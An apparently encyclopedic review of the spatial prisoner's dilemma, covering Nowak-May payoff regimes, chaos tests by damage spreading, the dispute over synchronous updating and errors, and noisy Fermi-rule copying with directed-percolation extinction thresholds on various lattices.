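So far S has been 0. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a four-neighbour grid and let cooperators lose by meeting a defector, which makes the game a true prisoner's dilemma. By comparing players' scores along the border between a domain of cooperators and a domain of defectors, they derived five regimes. After rescaling to R = 1 and P = 0, with S at or below 0, the conditions are:

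| Regime | Payoffs | Outcome from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| A | T below 4/3 and S above T/2 − 1 | Cooperators hold a majority in large domains |
| B | T above 4/3 and S above 2T − 3 | Clusters keep growing and splitting, with cooperators in the minority |
| C | T from 4/3 to 2 and S between T − 3 and 2T − 3 | Cooperators survive in small, separate clusters |
| D | All other payoffs with T below 4 | Defectors take over |
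| E | T above 4 | Defectors take over |

Regimes D and E differ only for special starting configurations. In D, two domains can coexist if the border between them is perfectly straight, whereas in E even a defector with a single cooperating neighbour outscores every cooperator.

At T = 4/3, a cooperator inside a domain, which scores 4, ties with a defector that touches three cooperators, which scores 3T. Below 4/3, such defectors cannot spread because the cooperators at the border have better-scoring cooperators behind them. At S = 2T − 3, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours, which scores 3 + S, ties with a defector with two cooperating neighbours, which scores 2T. When S is above this value, such cooperators can win over such defectors.

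Schweitzer and colleagues illustrated regimes A to C by placing one 3 by 3 block of cooperators on a 40 by 40 grid of defectors. With T = 1.2 and S = −0.2 (regime A), the block grew to cover just over half the grid. With T = 1.36 and the same S (regime B), it grew, split and kept changing. With T = 1.75 and S = −0.5 (regime C), it gained one cooperator on each side and stopped growing at 13 cooperators. Several such clusters can coexist only if they are far enough apart, since a defector trapped between two of them may score enough to spread into both.

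On the weak prisoner's dilemma line, where S = 0, regime A runs from T = 1 to 4/3, B from 4/3 to 3/2 and C from 3/2 to 2. Nowak gives the same range as B's for constantly changing patterns on this grid. Inside the prisoner's dilemma square, regime B is a triangle that narrows from that range to a point at T = 4/3 and S = −1/3, covering about 3% of the square. Games in which a cooperator pays a cost to give a benefit, with T + S = 1, touch the triangle only at that point. The textbook example, with T = 2 and S = −0.5, lies on the border between C and D, and defectors take over from a random start.

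### Testing for chaos by changing one player

A grid that keeps changing may be chaotic, or it may be repeating a simple cycle. In a chaotic system, two runs that start almost identically diverge until they no longer resemble each other. To test for this, researchers run two copies of the grid that initially differ only in the strategies of one or a few players, and track how many sites differ later. This test is called damage spreading, and the number of sites that differ is the Hamming distance. Dividing it by the total number of sites gives the distance as a fraction of the grid.

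Alfaro and Sanjuán applied the test to the original model with self-interaction. They divided the fraction of differing sites by the fraction expected for two unrelated random grids with the same share of cooperators, p. That expected fraction is 2p(1 − p), or 0.42 when 30% cooperate. For T between 1.8 and 2, the ratio ended close to 1, so changing one player eventually made the two grids about as different as unrelated ones. For other values of T, the ratio stayed at or near 0.

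The time this took increased in proportion to the grid's width, at about 0.56 generations per site. Since a player can affect others at most two sites away in each generation, crossing the full width takes at least 0.5 generations per site. The difference therefore spreads almost as fast as the rules allow. The number of affected sites grows roughly like the area behind a moving front, which is slower than the exponential growth typical of textbook chaos. The share of cooperators ends up the same in both copies, so it can be predicted even though the specific sites that will cooperate cannot.

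The shape of the grid also affects whether chaos appears. Nowak reported only fairly static patterns for the prisoner's dilemma on a hexagonal grid, and found no game that produced chaos when the players were placed irregularly. On a three-dimensional cubic grid, *Spatial chaos in the Nowak-May game in three dimensions* (2021) finds chaos unless the payoff parameter is small, and attributes this to the larger number of neighbours.

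A quicker test is the Derrida slope, the average number of sites that differ after just one generation for each site initially changed, when the changed sites are few and far apart. Small differences grow at first if the slope is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

For example, suppose both copies of a four-neighbour grid are full of cooperators, except for one defector in the second copy, with S = 0 and T = 1.2. The defector scores 4.8. Its neighbours score 3 and the cooperators behind them score 4, so all four neighbours copy the defector. One difference has become five, which gives a slope of 5. In the next generation the four new defectors score only 3.6 each, less than the 4 scored by cooperators farther out, so no site switches and the difference stays at five sites for ever. With T = 1.4 the new defectors score 4.2 each, and the difference grows to 13 sites and then 25. The slope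 is 5 whether or not the difference keeps growing.

### A map of chaos across all four games

Aydogmus therefore measured both the slope and the long-run Hamming distance across the payoff plane, using the four-neighbour grid without self-interaction. The combination gives four regimes:

| Regime | Derrida slope | Long-run difference between the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Below 1 | Close to none |
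| Transient chaos | Above 1 | Close to none |
| Sustained chaos | Above 1 | Persists |
| Subcritical chaos | Below 1 | Persists |

Transient chaos occurs in large parts of the parameter plane. In the harmony game with 20% cooperators at the start, for example, small differences between two copies of the grid grow at first, but both copies end in full cooperation and so become identical.

To explain the borders between regimes, Aydogmus worked out when a cooperator and a defector at the edge of a small pattern score the same. Each such balance is a straight line in the payoff plane:

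| Pattern | Equal scores | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Lone defector among cooperators | 3 + S = 4T | S = 4T − 3 |
| Lone cooperator among defectors | 4S = T | S = T/4 |
| Pair of cooperators among defectors | 1 + 3S = T | S = (T − 1)/3 |
| Alternating stripes | 2 + 2S = 2T | S = T − 1 |
| Cooperator jutting out of a stripe | 3 + S = 2T | S = 2T − 3 |
| Defector jutting out of a stripe | 2 + 2S = T | S = T/2 − 1 |
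| Oblique border | 1 + 3S = 3T | S = T − 1/3 |
| Defector next to the core of a cluster | 4 = 3T | T = 4/3 |

Three of these lines (S = 2T − 3, S = T/2 − 1 and T = 4/3) also separate regimes that Schweitzer and colleagues describe. Aydogmus adds the link to measured chaos across all four games.

The lines are a simplification, because each compares two players while the copy-the-best rule compares five. For instance, a lone defector that outscores its neighbours keeps its own site, but its neighbours copy it only if 4T also exceeds the 4 scored by the cooperators behind them. The main evidence for the lines is therefore how closely they match the simulated borders.

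The lines that matter for the slope depend on the starting share of cooperators. With 20%, the border follows the lines for pairs of cooperators and for stripes. With 80%, most of the grid resembles a field of cooperators with scattered defectors, and the border follows the lone-defector line. With 50%, many patterns are present, and a corridor with slopes above 1 runs through much of the snowdrift and stag-hunt squares.

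The region where differences persist depends much less on the initial mix. Aydogmus found that the same three lines bound it at all three starting shares. It lies to the right of T = 4/3, above S = 2T − 3 up to T = 1.6, and above S = (T − 1)/3 for larger T. Clusters keep forming and breaking up there, so the patterns that determine these lines appear whatever the initial mix. The region extends into the snowdrift square, and its part of the prisoner's dilemma square is the small triangle of regime B.

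Subcritical chaos appears when the population starts with 20% or 50% cooperators. With 20%, it occurs throughout the triangle between those three lines, which includes the weak prisoner's dilemma from T = 4/3 to 3/2, so the one-generation test misses the best-known chaotic range on this grid. Aydogmus confirmed that the differences persist on grids of up to 200 by 200 and in runs of up to 100,000 steps. The proposed explanation is that small disturbances die out but large ones sustain themselves, much as a smooth flow of liquid can withstand slight disturbances but become turbulent after a strong one.

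That explanation needs a more direct test. Aydogmus did not measure how large a disturbance has to be, and the long-run distances come from copies of the grid that differed only slightly at the start. The slope also describes only the first generation after a random start, when many cooperators are isolated and about to disappear. Differences between the copies may disappear with them, while the few differences that survive spread later, once clusters have formed. The slope could then be below 1 even if disturbances don't have to exceed some size to spread.

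The main scans used grids of only 50 by 50 players, though grids of 100 by 100 and 200 by 200 gave indistinguishable maps. The slope at each point came from 30 random starts. A more serious limit is that all players updated simultaneously and copied without error. Aydogmus expects random copying to blur the sharp borders.

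## Whether cooperation survives errors, uneven timing and a true dilemma

In the Nowak-May model, all players revise their strategies at the same moment, nobody makes a mistake, and a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. Critics began relaxing these assumptions within a year of the 1992 paper, and cooperation collapsed at the values of T that had made the model famous.

### One player at a time

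In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance repeated the run that had given Nowak and May their carpet-like patterns, starting with one defector in the centre of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. When all players revised their strategies together, the same symmetrical picture appeared. Huberman and Glance then divided each generation into steps so short that at most one player revised in each. Players still copied the highest scorer nearby and revised as often on average as before, but each now responded to up-to-date scores that reflected any earlier changes to the grid. Within about a hundred generations, everyone was defecting. Huberman and Glance report the same outcome from every start with at least one defector.

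The scores along a straight border help explain why timing matters so much. At T = 1.85, with self-interaction, border cooperators score 6 and border defectors score 5.55. If all the border defectors switch at once, the cooperators gain a row. If one switches before the others, the defectors on either side of it gain a cooperating neighbour and score 4 × 1.85 = 7.4, while their cooperating neighbours score at most 7. Those two defectors keep defecting, and the player that switched copies one of them at its next revision. The cooperators' advance therefore stalls, while defectors can still spread from corners.

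Huberman and Glance objected that synchronous updating requires a global clock. They accepted that seasons and biological rhythms can synchronise reproduction, but argued that in most social settings people act at unrelated times, and one pair may be finishing a game as another starts. Atoms in a magnet also interact without a common clock. A model that jumps from one generation to the next can produce complicated patterns that disappear when time is continuous. They therefore doubted that the 1992 results were evidence for the benefits of territory or for a universal long-run share of cooperators.

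Huberman and Glance also considered the defence that synchronous updating might represent slow information. In another experiment, players revised one at a time but used scores from an earlier moment. Longer delays led to more cooperation in the long run, and with delays of several generations the population also took longer to settle. They give no figures for these runs, and they argue that synchronous updating does not capture the complicated effects of delays. But the result weakens their case. They describe real players as acting on information that may be "imperfect and delayed", and by that description the run in which cooperation vanished was also unrealistic.

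### The replies of 1994

Nowak and May, joined by Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied in the journal that had published the criticism and in a longer paper, *More Spatial Games*. Huberman and Glance had tried only one combination of payoffs, so the replies covered T from 1 to 2, still with S = P = 0. They also let chance influence who takes over a site. Writing π for a player's score, the new rule was:

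probability of cooperating next = (sum of π^m over nearby cooperators)/(sum of π^m over all nearby players)

Both sums include the player who is revising. The exponent m sets how strongly scores count. With m = 0 they do not count. With m = 1 the rule is the Moran-type rule, and a neighbour scoring 9 has 1.5 times the influence of one scoring 6. With m = 10 it has about 58 times the influence, and as m grows without limit the rule becomes copy-the-best.

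In *Games on Grids*, Nowak and Sigmund (1999), writing from the modellers' side of the dispute, concede that under copy-the-best, cooperators survive at high T only with synchronous updating. They add that at lower T, cooperators persist over substantial ranges with either kind of timing, although the ranges differ. With m = 1, by contrast, cooperators survive at more values of T when players revise one at a time than when they all revise together.

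That last result is of limited help to cooperation, since the range is small with either timing. Nowak and Sigmund explain that players in a patch of cooperators cannot efficiently "export" their advantage when m = 1. For example, at T = 1.85 with self-interaction, a cooperator on a straight border has three cooperators behind it, which score 9 each. Under copy-the-best, their scores ensure that it keeps cooperating. With m = 1 they only make this more likely, and it defects with a probability of 27%. The border soon becomes ragged, which gives some defectors more cooperators to exploit.

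Random neighbourhoods and random dispersal made no essential difference to these results. But cooperation became easy to maintain, even with m = 1 and very large T, if sites surrounded by low scorers could remain empty. Defectors then ruined their own surroundings, and cooperators moved into the empty sites.

*More Spatial Games* also shows that a strategy can die out on a grid while earning more on average than its rival. Most defectors inside a large block score 0, and most cooperators far from it score 9, but neither group affects what happens at the border. If the few defectors there outscore the cooperators they touch, defection spreads. With m = 1, cooperators can disappear even when an isolated cooperator leaves more than one offspring on average, because their clusters stay small and random losses can wipe them out.

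The replies showed that cooperation could survive without a global clock, but they were less exact about how much of it survived. Grilo and Correia (2007), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, point out that the 1994 comparison consists of snapshots of the grid, which make the effect of timing hard to measure.

### Random errors and missed updates

The dispute resumed in *Nature* in 1996, when Mukherji and colleagues argued that cooperation was undermined if just 15% or so of players missed the simultaneous update. They also found that random errors in choosing a strategy sharply reduced cooperation.

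Both effects follow from the scores at T = 1.85. Suppose a row of border defectors is about to switch and one of them misses the update. It then has five cooperating neighbours, three across the old border and one on either side, and scores 9.25. This beats any cooperator's score, so all five copy it. An error inside a domain of cooperators does more damage, because all eight neighbours copy the accidental defector in the next generation. An accidental cooperator among defectors has almost no effect, because it soon disappears.

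Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1996) replied to the criticism in *Robustness of cooperation*. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) cite that reply and the two 1994 papers for the point that cooperation is much more robust at lower T. In their chapter, *Robustness and fragility*, from the textbook that reproduces the original simulations, they test the claim by changing one assumption at a time. The baseline is an 81 by 81 grid with T = 1.85, self-interaction and 90% cooperators at the start.

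| Change to the baseline | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| None | About 32% |
| 4% of revisions are random choices | About 15% |
| 5% of revisions are random choices | About 3% |
| No self-interaction | None, apart from small clusters left from the start |
| Players revise one at a time | None |
| P = 0.1 instead of 0 | None, apart from small clusters left from the start |

At 5% random choices, almost all the remaining cooperation comes from the errors themselves. Half of the random choices are to cooperate, which alone accounts for 2.5% of players. With low noise, the population can stay for a very long time in either coexistence or near-total defection, and the 15% figure is the average for coexistence only. Runs that start with few cooperators tend to enter near-total defection first. Random choices can move the population between the two states at any time, but the switch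 may take extremely long to happen.

The small clusters that survive without self-interaction, or with P = 0.1, need a high initial share of cooperators, and a little noise removes them. The result without self-interaction is expected, because blocks of cooperators cannot grow at a temptation of T = 1.85 unless players also play themselves. The test does not show what happens without self-interaction at lower values of T.

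### When cooperating with a defector has a cost

Raising P to 0.1 turns the weak prisoner's dilemma into a true one. Rescaled to R = 1 and P = 0, the game has T = 1.94 and S = −0.11. With this small change, cooperators can no longer advance along a straight border. In the original payoffs, a border cooperator scores 6. A border defector earns 5.55 from its three cooperating neighbours, as before, but it now also earns 0.1 from each of its five defecting neighbours and from playing itself, for a total of 6.15.

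This result is compatible with May's remark that a small positive P makes no qualitative difference, if P is small enough. At T = 1.85, the straight border keeps moving in the cooperators' favour until P reaches 0.075. Izquierdo and colleagues found that initial clusters could survive, though not grow, up to a P of about 0.58, where a border defector's score reaches the 9 earned by a cooperator in the middle of a block.

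Cooperation can survive all four changes together when temptation is lower. Izquierdo and colleagues also ran the model at T = 1.3 with 5% random choices, no self-interaction, one player revising at a time and P = 0.1. Cooperators started at only 25% of the population, but their long-run share was above one half. After rescaling, this game has T = 1.33 and S = −0.11, which puts it inside the prisoner's dilemma square, so this cooperation does not depend on the borderline payoffs of 1992.

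The border calculation shows why. When one defector on a straight border switches before the others, the defectors beside it score 4 × 1.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 5.6, but their cooperating neighbours score up to 6, so they switch too and the row fills in one player at a time. Errors also do less harm. A player who defects by mistake among cooperators scores 10.4 and can win over some neighbours, but the defectors in this small group soon have fewer cooperators to exploit. A defector with only five cooperating neighbours scores 6.8, less than the 8 of a surrounded cooperator.

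The run at T = 1.3 still used copy-the-best for the other 95% of revisions. Izquierdo and colleagues warn that this rule is an important source of cooperation in the model. Their noise also consists of occasional choices that ignore payoffs, whereas errors under the Fermi rule depend on payoff differences.

### Between all at once and one at a time

Grilo and Correia regard updating players strictly one at a time as no more realistic than updating them all at once. Interactions take time and overlap, so a player often has to decide before the results of other interactions are known. The number of active players also varies over time. In their model, each player is selected with probability α at each time step, and all selected players update their strategies simultaneously. Setting α = 1 gives synchronous updating, and very small values approximate updating one player at a time.

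They ran the 1994 rule on an 80 by 80 grid with eight neighbours and no self-interaction, for ten values of T from 1.02 to 1.7. They made updating less synchronous by lowering α from 1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, and averaged 30 runs per setting. As α fell, cooperation tended to decline for high m. For low m it tended to increase, which agrees with the 1994 snapshots.

Most of these changes were gradual, but under copy-the-best, a single step in α changed the share of cooperators by more than 0.1 at T = 1.15, 1.35 and 1.61. With m = 8 and T = 1.35, the shares at α = 1 and α = 0.1 differed by only 0.022, while the share at α = 0.5 differed from the synchronous share by 0.231. Comparing only the two extremes would have suggested that timing hardly mattered. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) also examines intermediate timing and presents evidence for a first-order phase transition,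 an abrupt jump from one long-run state to another.

Later, Grilo and Correia, in *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, traced the effect of timing mainly to the copying rule. As α changed, the share of cooperators stayed almost constant under proportional imitation but could change a great deal under the 1994 rule. Unlike the 1994 rule, proportional imitation never lets a player copy another with a lower score.

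To test whether this difference was responsible, they altered both rules. Timing began to matter when they let players using proportional imitation occasionally copy worse scorers. They then modified the 1994 rule so that players could switch only to the strategy with the larger total of π^m nearby, which made timing matter much less for m below 10. A strong tendency to copy the best neighbour also made the model sensitive to timing, but to a smaller degree. This second effect applies to the case that Huberman and Glance studied, since nobody copies a worse scorer under copy-the-best.

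Overall, asynchronous updating reduced cooperation only when players nearly always copied their best neighbour. When copying was noisier, it usually increased cooperation. It is therefore important to report a simulation's timing, but according to *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014), authors often use asynchronous updating without mentioning it.

### Where timing matters on the payoff plane

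Roca and colleagues compared the two extremes of update timing across all four games, using an eight-neighbour grid without self-interaction and the same number of revisions per player. Under proportional imitation, the final shares of cooperators and the paths towards them were very similar. The Moran-type rule produced some differences. Under copy-the-best, the only important differences were in the snowdrift game, with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. They concluded that timing affects the results only in exceptional cases.

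This comparison has two limits. In the prisoner's dilemma under proportional imitation, the grid supports almost no cooperation with either timing, so changing the timing cannot reduce cooperation much. Roca and colleagues also place Huberman and Glance's game in the sensitive corner, but that game lies on the corner's edge, at S = 0, and included self-interaction. Without self-interaction, cooperators almost vanish at T = 1.85 even when all players update at once. The map therefore shows which games are generally sensitive to timing, but it does not reproduce the 1993 experiment.

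Timing can also matter more when players are not limited to always cooperating or always defecting. EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations, includes a snowdrift game in which each player has its own probability of cooperating. When players on a grid update synchronously, the average probability is roughly 10%, compared with 30% in a well-mixed population with the same payoffs. If they update asynchronously, the grid raises cooperation above the well-mixed level.

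Huberman and Glance were right that the chaos and the steady 32% share of cooperators at T = 1.85 depend on all players updating at the same time, and Mukherji and colleagues were right that even modest errors or missed updates can destroy both. But results at one value of T could not support the broader doubt about whether territory sustains cooperation. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May were right that cooperators can survive uneven timing when temptation is lower, and the run at T = 1.3 extends their point to a true prisoner's dilemma with errors. Their defence is weakest when players copy in proportion to score, because cooperators then survived in only a narrow range of T in their own simulations.

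## Noisy copying and the extinction of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma

The random errors that critics added to copy-the-best did not depend on payoffs. Under the Fermi rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. Szabó and Tőke applied this rule to the spatial prisoner's dilemma in 1998, with players revising one at a time. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) write in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* that simulations with such asynchronous updating have since become the mainstream of the field.

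### One random neighbour instead of the best one

Under the Fermi rule, a cooperator at the border compares its score with that of one random neighbour. If that neighbour is a defector, the high-scoring cooperators behind the border have no influence on whether it switches to defection, whereas under copy-the-best they can prevent it from switching. Straight borders soon become ragged, and the frozen patterns of the deterministic model disappear. Szabó and Fáth report that the population always ends in full cooperation, full defection or a mixture whose composition does not depend on the starting arrangement.

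The noise K determines how much the size of a payoff difference affects copying. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are neighbours on a four-neighbour grid without self-interaction, with T = 1.05 and S = 0. If each has two cooperating neighbours, the cooperator scores 2 and the defector 2.1. At K = 0.01, the cooperator copies the defector with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.1/0.01)) = 0.99995. At K = 0.3, the probability is only 0.58.

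Cooperators win by larger margins. If the defector has only one cooperating neighbour, it scores 1.05 and the cooperator leads by 0.95.

| Scores of the two neighbours | Chance of copying the better scorer at K = 0.01 | At K = 0.3 | At K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector 2.1, cooperator 2 | 0.99995 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Cooperator 2, defector 1.05 | Almost 1 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

When the noise level K is 0.3, the defector's small payoff lead has little effect on whether a player copies a neighbour, but the cooperator's large lead still nearly always determines it. At K = 0.01 both leads determine it, and at K = 3 neither has much effect.

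### The thresholds of 1998

Szabó and Tőke studied the weak prisoner's dilemma on grids of 200 by 200 to 1,000 by 1,000 players, where each player played against its four neighbours and itself. They started from random arrangements and measured the long-run share of cooperators at different values of T.

At K = 0.5, everyone ends up cooperating when T is below 1.2687, both strategies coexist between 1.2687 and 1.6644, and everyone defects above 1.6644. At K = 0.1, cooperators survive up to T = 1.8472. Their share falls in steps as T rises, with sharp drops near T = 4/3 and T = 3/2, where scores tie in the deterministic model. At T = 1.4, cooperators make up just over half the population.

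Noise allows cooperators to take over completely at values of T where the deterministic model leaves isolated defectors. A lone defector among cooperators scores 4T, more than the 4 scored by each of its neighbours, so a neighbour eventually copies it. The two defectors then score 3T each. If T is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 scored by the cooperators beside them, and one of the pair soon switches to cooperation. Sometimes the original defector is the one that switches, so over many repetitions the defector's position moves randomly around the grid. When such defectors meet, they can merge into one group, and an occasional copying mistake can eliminate a group. Below the lower threshold, groups are lost faster than they split, and defectors disappear.

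Under the same rule, cooperators fare worse in the eight-neighbour version. They died out before T reached 1.4 at K = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, whereas both strategies persist up to T = 2 in Nowak and May's deterministic version. Szabó and Tőke attribute the difference to cooperators no longer advancing steadily along straight borders.

### How the last cooperators disappear

Just below the upper threshold, cooperators live in small colonies scattered among defectors. Players at the edge of a colony keep switching between cooperation and defection, so the colony constantly changes size and shape and wanders across the grid. Some colonies split. Others meet and merge, which improves their chances of survival, while an isolated colony may shrink and vanish. Cooperators persist as long as colonies split often enough to replace those that vanish. Raising T makes colonies vanish more often, until splitting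 can no longer replace them fast enough.

Players can only copy strategies that their neighbours already use, so a new colony of cooperators cannot appear where no neighbour cooperates. Physicists call full defection an absorbing state, which the population can enter but never leave. The contact process, a simple model of an epidemic, also has an absorbing state. Infected sites infect their neighbours and recover at random times, and once the last one has recovered, the disease cannot return. Near extinction, cooperation spreads and dies out like the infection in this model.

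The transition is continuous, which means that the long-run share of cooperators shrinks towards zero as T approaches the threshold, rather than jumping to zero from some higher value. Close to the threshold T_c, the share follows a power law:

share of cooperators ∝ (T_c − T)^β

Szabó and Tőke measured β as 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5. For the extinction of defectors at K = 0.5, where the share of defectors follows a similar law, they obtained 0.62 ± 0.05. All three agree with the value of about 0.583 for a large family of two-dimensional models known as the directed percolation class. The class is named after liquid seeping through a porous material in only one direction, which corresponds to time in the game.

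With β = 0.583, halving the distance to the threshold reduces the share of cooperators by a third. If β were 1, the share would fall linearly and halve each time. The curve is therefore steepest at the threshold, where a tiny change in T can take cooperators from a modest share to none.

Peter Grassberger and Hans-Karl Janssen conjectured that a model belongs to the directed percolation class if it has short-range interactions, one absorbing state and no special symmetry, and if a single quantity describes its state. Payoffs, noise and the type of lattice change the threshold but not the exponent β. The game has two absorbing states, full cooperation and full defection, because copying cannot change a population that has only one strategy. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, explain that full cooperation does not matter here because a few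 defectors can invade it when T is above 1, so only full defection is stable.

Villegas and Meloni tested the classification on triangular lattices of up to 4,096 by 4,096 players, each with six neighbours. They placed one cooperator among defectors and recorded how long cooperation survived, running the model hundreds of millions of times in total. At the threshold, the probability of survival fell with time t as t^(−0.44), close to the exponent of −0.4505 for directed percolation. Cooperation was therefore about 36% as likely to survive to time 10t as to time t. A game played in groups of three on the same lattice had a very different threshold but almost the same exponents.

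Simulating these transitions takes a lot of computing time. Near the threshold, colonies of cooperators lie far apart and the population settles slowly, so researchers need larger grids and longer runs as they approach it. On a small grid, the last few colonies can all die out by chance while T is still below the threshold. Szabó and Fáth wrote in 2007 that accurately measuring a cooperator share of about 1% could take several weeks on a personal computer.

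### The effect of noise on three lattices

In 2005, Szabó and colleagues mapped how the extinction threshold varies with K, without self-interaction and with S at its boundary value of 0. They compared three lattices on which every player has four neighbours, so that differences in the number of games could not affect the result.

The square lattice is the four-neighbour grid, which contains no triangles. The Kagome lattice consists of triangles that meet at their corners, so each player belongs to two of them. The remaining lattice consists of cliques, groups of four players who are all neighbours of each other, and each player also has one neighbour in another clique.

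| Lattice | Clustering coefficient | Threshold T as K approaches 0 | Effect of raising K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 1 | Threshold rises to a peak near K = 0.32, then falls back towards 1 |
| Four-site cliques | 1/2 | 1 | Almost the same as on the square lattice |
| Kagome | 1/3 | 3/2 | Threshold falls steadily |

On the square lattice, both too little and too much noise eliminate cooperators. At T = 1.03, for example, Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators survive only if K is between 0.084 and 1.151. They also describe a 2006 experiment in which Matjaž Perc kept K very low but added random fluctuations to the payoffs. Cooperation again peaked at an intermediate level of randomness, so the effect does not depend on the exact form of the noise.

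The thresholds at zero noise take round values because only the order of the scores matters there. With S = 0, a cooperator next to a defector scores a whole number from 0 to 3, and a defector next to a cooperator scores T, 2T, 3T or 4T. For T above 1, the order of two such scores can change only at T = 3/2, 2 or 3, so every value of T between 1 and 3/2 gives the same model at zero noise. Cooperators therefore survive either throughout that range, as on the Kagome lattice, or nowhere in it, as on the other two lattices.

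### Why triangles can replace noise

Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, explain how cooperation spreads through triangles that share single corners. Suppose that one triangle of cooperators sits among defectors on the Kagome lattice. Each cooperator scores 2, and each defector next to the triangle scores T. At low noise, the growth then proceeds as follows:

1. One of the neighbouring defectors copies a cooperator. This recruit has only one cooperating neighbour and scores 1, while the cooperator it copied now scores 3.
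2. The recruit and that cooperator share another neighbour, which still defects. It now has two cooperating neighbours and scores 2T.
3. If T is below 3/2, then 2T is less than 3, so this defector is likely to copy the well-placed cooperator before the recruit switches back. The three now form a new triangle of cooperators.

Repeating the process produces a branching chain of triangles. Growth stops where two branches approach the same defector, because that defector can exploit cooperators in both. This leaves room for defectors, so they coexist with cooperators.

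On the square lattice, a comparable cluster fails at the third step. Each cooperator in a 2 by 2 block scores 2. If the defector above the top left cooperator switches, the defector above the top right cooperator then has two cooperating neighbours and scores 2T. Those neighbours, the new cooperator and the top right cooperator, score 1 and 2. The top left cooperator now scores 3, but it is not a neighbour of the remaining defector. At zero noise that defector will therefore never switch, and the top right cooperator may copy it instead.

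Moderate noise makes this failure less certain. At T = 1.05 and K = 0.3, the defector that scores 2.1 copies the cooperator that scores 2 with a probability of 0.42 whenever it compares itself with that neighbour. This irrational choice fills in the row and lets the cluster grow. When the payoff gap is larger, the higher-scoring strategy still usually prevails at this level of noise, so the colonies do not dissolve. They dissolve at much higher K, because having several cooperating neighbours no longer protects a cooperator.

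The clique lattice has more triangles than the Kagome lattice, but cooperation needs overlapping triangles that extend across the whole network, and here they stop at the edge of each clique. If a clique of four cooperators recruits a defector from the next clique, the recruit scores 1. Its three defecting clique-mates score T each, and none of them is a neighbour of the cooperator that the recruit copied. They have no reason to copy the recruit, which soon switches back to defection.

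Szabó and colleagues conjectured that zero noise is best for cooperation wherever such a connected web of triangles exists. Their preliminary runs on the eight-neighbour grid and the triangular lattice fitted this conjecture, as did the extinction of cooperators at vanishing noise on cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles. A one-dimensional chain with links to second neighbours is an exception, since cooperators die out at low noise despite its overlapping triangles. Vukov and colleagues found the same contrast on random networks with four neighbours per player, where the threshold peaked near K = 0.37 without triangles and at zero noise with randomly connected triangles.

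Related evidence comes from the public goods game, in which group members can pay into a pot that is multiplied and shared equally among the group. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) simulated this game at K = 0.001 in *Cooperation in regular lattices*. On the four-neighbour grid, cooperators survived only when the multiplier exceeded the group size, at which point contributing pays for itself. On the eight-neighbour, triangular and Kagome lattices, they survived with multipliers between half the group size and the full group size.

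### How small the surviving region is

The 1998 thresholds come from a model with self-interaction, which makes the effect of the grid look stronger than it is in most later models. Szabó and Fáth report that without self-interaction, cooperators and defectors coexist from T = 0.9520 to T = 1.0728 at K = 0.4, which is close to the best noise level for the four-neighbour grid. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when T is above 1, so cooperators survive in it over a range of about 0.07, compared with 0.66 with self-interaction at K = 0.5. Without self-interaction, defectors disappear only when T is below 0.9520, so cooperators never take over completely in the prisoner's dilemma.

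The difference from copy-the-best is just as large. On the same grid without self-interaction, clusters of cooperators can grow up to T = 3/2 when players synchronously copy their best neighbour. Most of that range depends on the copying rule and the timing of updates.

These figures all come from the weak prisoner's dilemma. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, made cooperation costly by setting T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r is c/(b − c), the cost of helping divided by its net benefit. On the four-neighbour grid at K = 0.1, cooperators died out at r = 0.0211, again with an exponent consistent with directed percolation. At that point T = 1.021 and S = −0.021, so the game is barely inside the prisoner's dilemma square. Hauert and Szabó write that benefits must exceed costs by a factor of 20, but their threshold corresponds to a factor of about 48.

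Even as r approached 0, where cooperators give up almost nothing by helping, the share of cooperators approached only 0.635. This share equals the average payoff per game in that limit, because a player gets one point from each cooperating neighbour whether the player cooperates or defects.

Spatial structure can even make it harder for cooperators to survive. In a well-mixed population with T = 1.1, they survive whenever S is above 0. On the triangular lattice at K = 1, Villegas and Meloni found that cooperators need S above 0.03754, a threshold inside the snowdrift square, so no prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1 supports them at that noise level. The triangular lattice does support cooperators at low noise, according to Szabó and colleagues, so this result reflects the high K as well as the lattice.

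### What the mean-field and pair approximations miss

Researchers have tried to calculate these thresholds without simulating every player. The mean-field approximation treats the lattice as a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators. With four neighbours and S = 0, the Fermi rule then gives

dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh(4x(T − 1)/(2K))

Since tanh has the same sign as its argument, K changes only the speed of change, and the threshold stays at the well-mixed value of T = 1 on every lattice. This threshold is correct in the limit of very high noise, but the equation misses all the coexistence described above because it leaves out clustering.

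The pair approximation allows for clustering between immediate neighbours by tracking how often two neighbours both cooperate, both defect or differ. Suppose that 20% of players cooperate and 10% of neighbouring pairs consist of two cooperators. A cooperator's neighbour then cooperates with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, rather than 0.2. The frequency of larger groups has to be estimated from the pairs. For three players in a row with strategies s, s′ and s″, the estimate is

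p(s, s′, s″) ≈ p(s, s′) × p(s′, s″)/p(s′)

In the example, three cooperators in a row have a frequency of 0.1 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.05. Mean-field theory would give 0.2³ = 0.008.

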